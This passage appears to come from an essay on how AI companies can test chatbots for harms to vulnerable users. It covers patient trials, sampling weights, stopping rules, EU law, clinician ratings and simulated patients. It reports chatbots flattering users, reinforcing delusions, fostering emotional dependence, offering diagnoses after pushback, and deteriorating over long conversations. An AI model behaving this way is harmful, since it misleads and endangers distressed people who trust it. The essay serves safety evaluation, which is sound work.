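To protect participants, Kim and colleagues let them stop at any time on full pay, had researchers trained in counselling watch for distress, and gave everyone a break and a debriefing. They also turned away seven applicants who showed possible symptoms of trauma. Turning them away was sensible, but it meant that even a study designed around affected people excluded some of those the chatbot might have hurt most.

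These participants had known about the stereotype for years, but someone with a growing delusion doesn't know what to look for. A company testing for sycophancy might learn more from people who have recovered from a delusion and can recognise the kind of reply that first drew them in. The company would need to ask their doctors whether the work could make them ill again.

### Patients who use chatbots under supervision

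Researchers can recruit people in distress. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) used the paid platform Prolific to survey people who had turned to a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recently had a mental health problem, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. The survey asked about chatbots participants had already used, so it did not expose anyone to an unreleased model.

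Other researchers have observed patients using a chatbot. *The Digital Mirror* describes a month-long trial by Heinz and colleagues with 210 patients who had conditions such as depression. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that this trial had no adverse events. It also reports no serious adverse events in its own pilot study, in which therapists could monitor students' conversations with a therapy chatbot. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required them to contact the participant.

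*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial closer to what an AI company would need. For two weeks, 81 people used a version of the therapy chatbot Woebot with generative AI, and 79 used an older version that followed fixed rules. The researchers assigned the versions at random, and neither they nor the participants knew who had which.

These trials show that supervised testing is feasible, but they reveal little about rare harms. Even if all 210 patients in Heinz's trial had used the chatbot and none had an adverse event, that would rule out only rates above about 1.4%. The chatbots were also built for therapy, and a general chatbot that has learned to please its users may behave differently.

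People with psychosis are largely missing from this research. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* mentions a supervised hospital pilot that had no incidents but excluded actively psychotic patients. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Supporting our young patients with psychosis and depression using AI* announces a programme, starting in 2026, to develop a chatbot that will deliver a psychological treatment to young people with psychosis. No completed trial appears to have tested how people with psychosis respond to a general chatbot under supervision.

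### Over-recruiting isolated users at a known rate

A company can recruit enough vulnerable people to study through a clinic or a paid platform, but it can't use that sample to tell how common a harm is among all users. To estimate that as well, the company has to choose testers at random and record each person's chance of being chosen.

The invented chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are isolated heavy users. The company doesn't know who is isolated, so it sends a short questionnaire to a random tenth of its users. If everyone answers, the company finds 10,000 isolated heavy users. It invites half of them to the test, along with one in 18 of the other 90,000 respondents, which gives 5,000 testers from each group.

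An isolated user's chance of being in the test was 1/10 × 1/2, or one in 20, and any other user's was 1/10 × 1/18, or one in 180. The company can therefore weight each isolated tester by 20 and each of the others by 180 to represent all its users. If the new version harms an additional 5% of isolated users and 0.1% of others, a test that splits each group evenly between the old and new versions would typically give estimates of 3.9–6.1% added harm for isolated users and about 0.4–0.8% for all users.

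In the same example, 200 isolated people, or one in 500, answered an open call. Nobody set that rate, and if hardier people were more likely to join, weighting every volunteer by 500 would misrepresent isolated users as a whole. Random selection gives all isolated users the same chance of an invitation, even if the company has never measured hardiness.

This advantage shrinks when people decline, as most did in the Facebook vaccine survey. Still, a company that sends invitations knows who refused and can offer a random sample of them more money or a shorter test, which it can't do with people who never noticed an open call.

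### Whether to let vulnerable people test a model

The case against recruiting vulnerable people is that the test might harm them. Their consent may also be less valid than it appears. Someone in a manic episode may agree to anything, and someone who depends on a chatbot may feel unable to refuse early access to the next version.

Leaving vulnerable people out of tests doesn't remove the risk, though, because they will use the same model after release, without having consented and with nobody monitoring them. In the example, the new version would harm about five more people than the old version if 100 isolated people tested it, and about 5,000 more if the company released it to all 100,000 isolated users.

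Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, as revised in 2024, researchers should weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against those of including them. Research on vulnerable people should respond to their needs, and should normally include them only if it can't be done with less vulnerable people. The declaration covers medical research and does not bind a company testing a chatbot, but its reasoning still applies. Testing a chatbot for harms related to delusions might meet these conditions, but testing whether people like its new voice would not.

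The comparison between five people and 5,000 also assumes that the test can stop the release. If the company would release the new version whatever the result, it would have harmed five people for nothing. It should therefore decide in advance what result would end the test. Suppose the old version harms 2% of isolated users, the new one may harm 7%, and 100 isolated people try the new version. The table shows two possible stopping rules.

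| The company stops after | Chance of stopping if the new version harms 2% | Chance of stopping if it harms 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cases of harm | 14% | 93% |
| 6 cases of harm | 2% | 71% |

Stopping at four cases would protect the testers better but cause more false alarms. Delaying a chatbot update by a few weeks because of a false alarm seems a small drawback. Either rule works only if someone notices the cases, so the company would need clinicians to follow the conversations and, with each tester's permission, a friend or relative to contact.

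Honest consent would require telling testers that the model might flatter them and that this could hurt them. An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that this warning would not spoil the test, because explicit warnings had no clear effect on how much a sycophantic chatbot influenced people.

### What European law requires

Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions before release. A national authority must approve the company's plan, and the company must monitor the test and report serious incidents. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability must receive appropriate protection. A test can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six. Article 61 requires informed consent, so the company must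 explain the test's purpose and length, any possible inconvenience and the participant's rights.

These articles would not normally cover a general chatbot. They apply when a company intends its system for a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants or marking exams, and the list does not include companionship or emotional support. A chatbot sold as a treatment might instead count as a medical device, and the EU has separate rules for clinical studies of those.

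An AI company could still follow the two articles voluntarily. Six months would be long enough to observe some harms that a two-week test misses. But the special protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability wouldn't obviously cover a healthy adult who has just lost a parent. The Act also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's output, which would be hard to guarantee once a chatbot has convinced someone that he has a mission.

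### Clinicians as judges

Clinicians can judge a model's replies without any patient having to use it. For its October 2025 update of GPT-5, OpenAI had help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers, rated replies and advised on how ChatGPT should respond. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new version and earlier models. They found that the new version gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm.

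The experts agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies, which OpenAI called "fair" agreement. Chance could account for much of this agreement. Two people who each approved of half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If they each approved of 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, only slightly less than 71%.

Better instructions might not do much to reduce disagreement between clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from AI models after extensive training in how to apply the criteria. The study concluded that they still disagreed because they held different principles about what a good reply is and what AI should do. If clinicians disagree in this way, a company that averages their scores is still choosing between their views, and it would do better to choose openly.

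The update also did better on the automated tests that OpenAI had built from its models' failures. On mental health, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% with the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6% with the October version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On emotional reliance, the same report shows a rise from 50.7% to 97.6%.

The 27.3% does not mean that the August version failed nearly three quarters of distressed users. Suppose a model replies badly in 100 of 10,000 conversations with such users, and the company builds a test from 80 of the failures and 20 of the successes. The model will fail about 80% of the test, although it failed in only 1% of the real conversations. The company could calculate the 1% rate from the test result if it had recorded how it sampled the failures and successes, but not if it had just collected difficult examples.

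Such a test can also exaggerate an improvement, because some of the failures happened by chance and would not recur even with the same model. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. In the tests, bad replies fell by about 90% on mental health and 95% on emotional reliance, but OpenAI estimated that the same update reduced them by only 65% and 80% in real conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions in tests and in real conversations were about the same.

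### Simulated patients

A clinician who rates a single reply can't see how a conversation develops. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that psychiatrists at Stanford University who tested GPT-5 praised its specific advice but found that it missed harmful patterns in longer conversations. To test long conversations without risk to patients, researchers often have a second model play the patient. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, for example, describes a chatbot that researchers tested on simulated patients instead of real patients in crisis, for ethical reasons.

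Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as seeking validation or help with something risky. A version of Claude played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An AI judge rated the chatbots' replies.

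The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and their behaviour got worse as conversations went on. They behaved significantly better with simulated healthy users who had the same six aims. Healthy volunteers could therefore miss much of the problem even if they asked for the same things. But these conversations don't show how often the problem arises in practice, because the simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure.

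*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated adolescents aged 13–17. Twelve clinicians helped design the evaluation, which began with 106 scenarios. At certain points, such as when the chatbot suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and had the simulated teenager accept in one copy and decline in the other. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could isolate the effect of the teenager's response. They could not do this with real teenagers, who can't have the same conversation twice.

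They ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. When the teenager declined help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points. When the teenager challenged a refusal, the chatbots became 11.8 points more likely to overstep by offering a mental health diagnosis. Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks. The rate was 24.9% when their instructions identified the user as a teenager and required them to put safety first. These instructions greatly reduced failures on emotional dependence but not failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, which stayed at 52%.

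The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a check in a scenario if it failed in any copy of the conversation, so its average conversation was safer than these percentages suggest. The percentages are therefore not rates for real teenagers either.

### How simulated patients differ from real ones

Individual simulated patients can be convincing. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 27 clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges they reviewed as broadly plausible or apparently genuine. Clinicians also found Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers realistic, though no adolescents checked them.

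Simulated patients are less realistic as a group than individually. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) found that 97.3% of simulated patients with elevated symptoms met a basic diagnostic rule for depression. But 18.2% of all simulated patients scored high enough to need treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had filled in the same questionnaires. On a nine-question depression test, real people with fairly severe symptoms answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while simulated patients with the same total scores did so at most 4.5% of the time. Simulated patients tend to have every symptom to a middling degree, whereas a real patient may feel hopeless but sleep well. Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real ones.

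Simulated patients who have every symptom can make a chatbot look better than it is, because they are easier to recognise. In simulated interviews, a tool that assumed everyone had all the symptoms would have done as well as one that identified each person's symptoms. Giving the model that played the patient a real person's pattern of symptoms to act out restored between half and two thirds of the missing variety.

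Simulated patients may also be too forthcoming. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients described their problems sooner and more neatly than human actors did. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians found that simulated users usually conveyed the intended level of suicide risk but less reliably showed the intended degree of openness about it.

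Human actors might simulate patients better than models do. *The Average Patient* includes a study in which students pretended to have psychological symptoms after an injury. They answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same scores, while the highest ratio for any model was 0.37. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, doctors and psychologists at a Swiss clinic played the patients to avoid putting real ones at risk. Actors cost more than a model, but a company could use a few hundred conversations with them to check its simulations.

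Actors and models that play patients cannot show how a bad reply affects someone who is ill. If a simulated patient stops taking his medication after a chatbot praises his courage, that is only a model's prediction of what a real patient would do.
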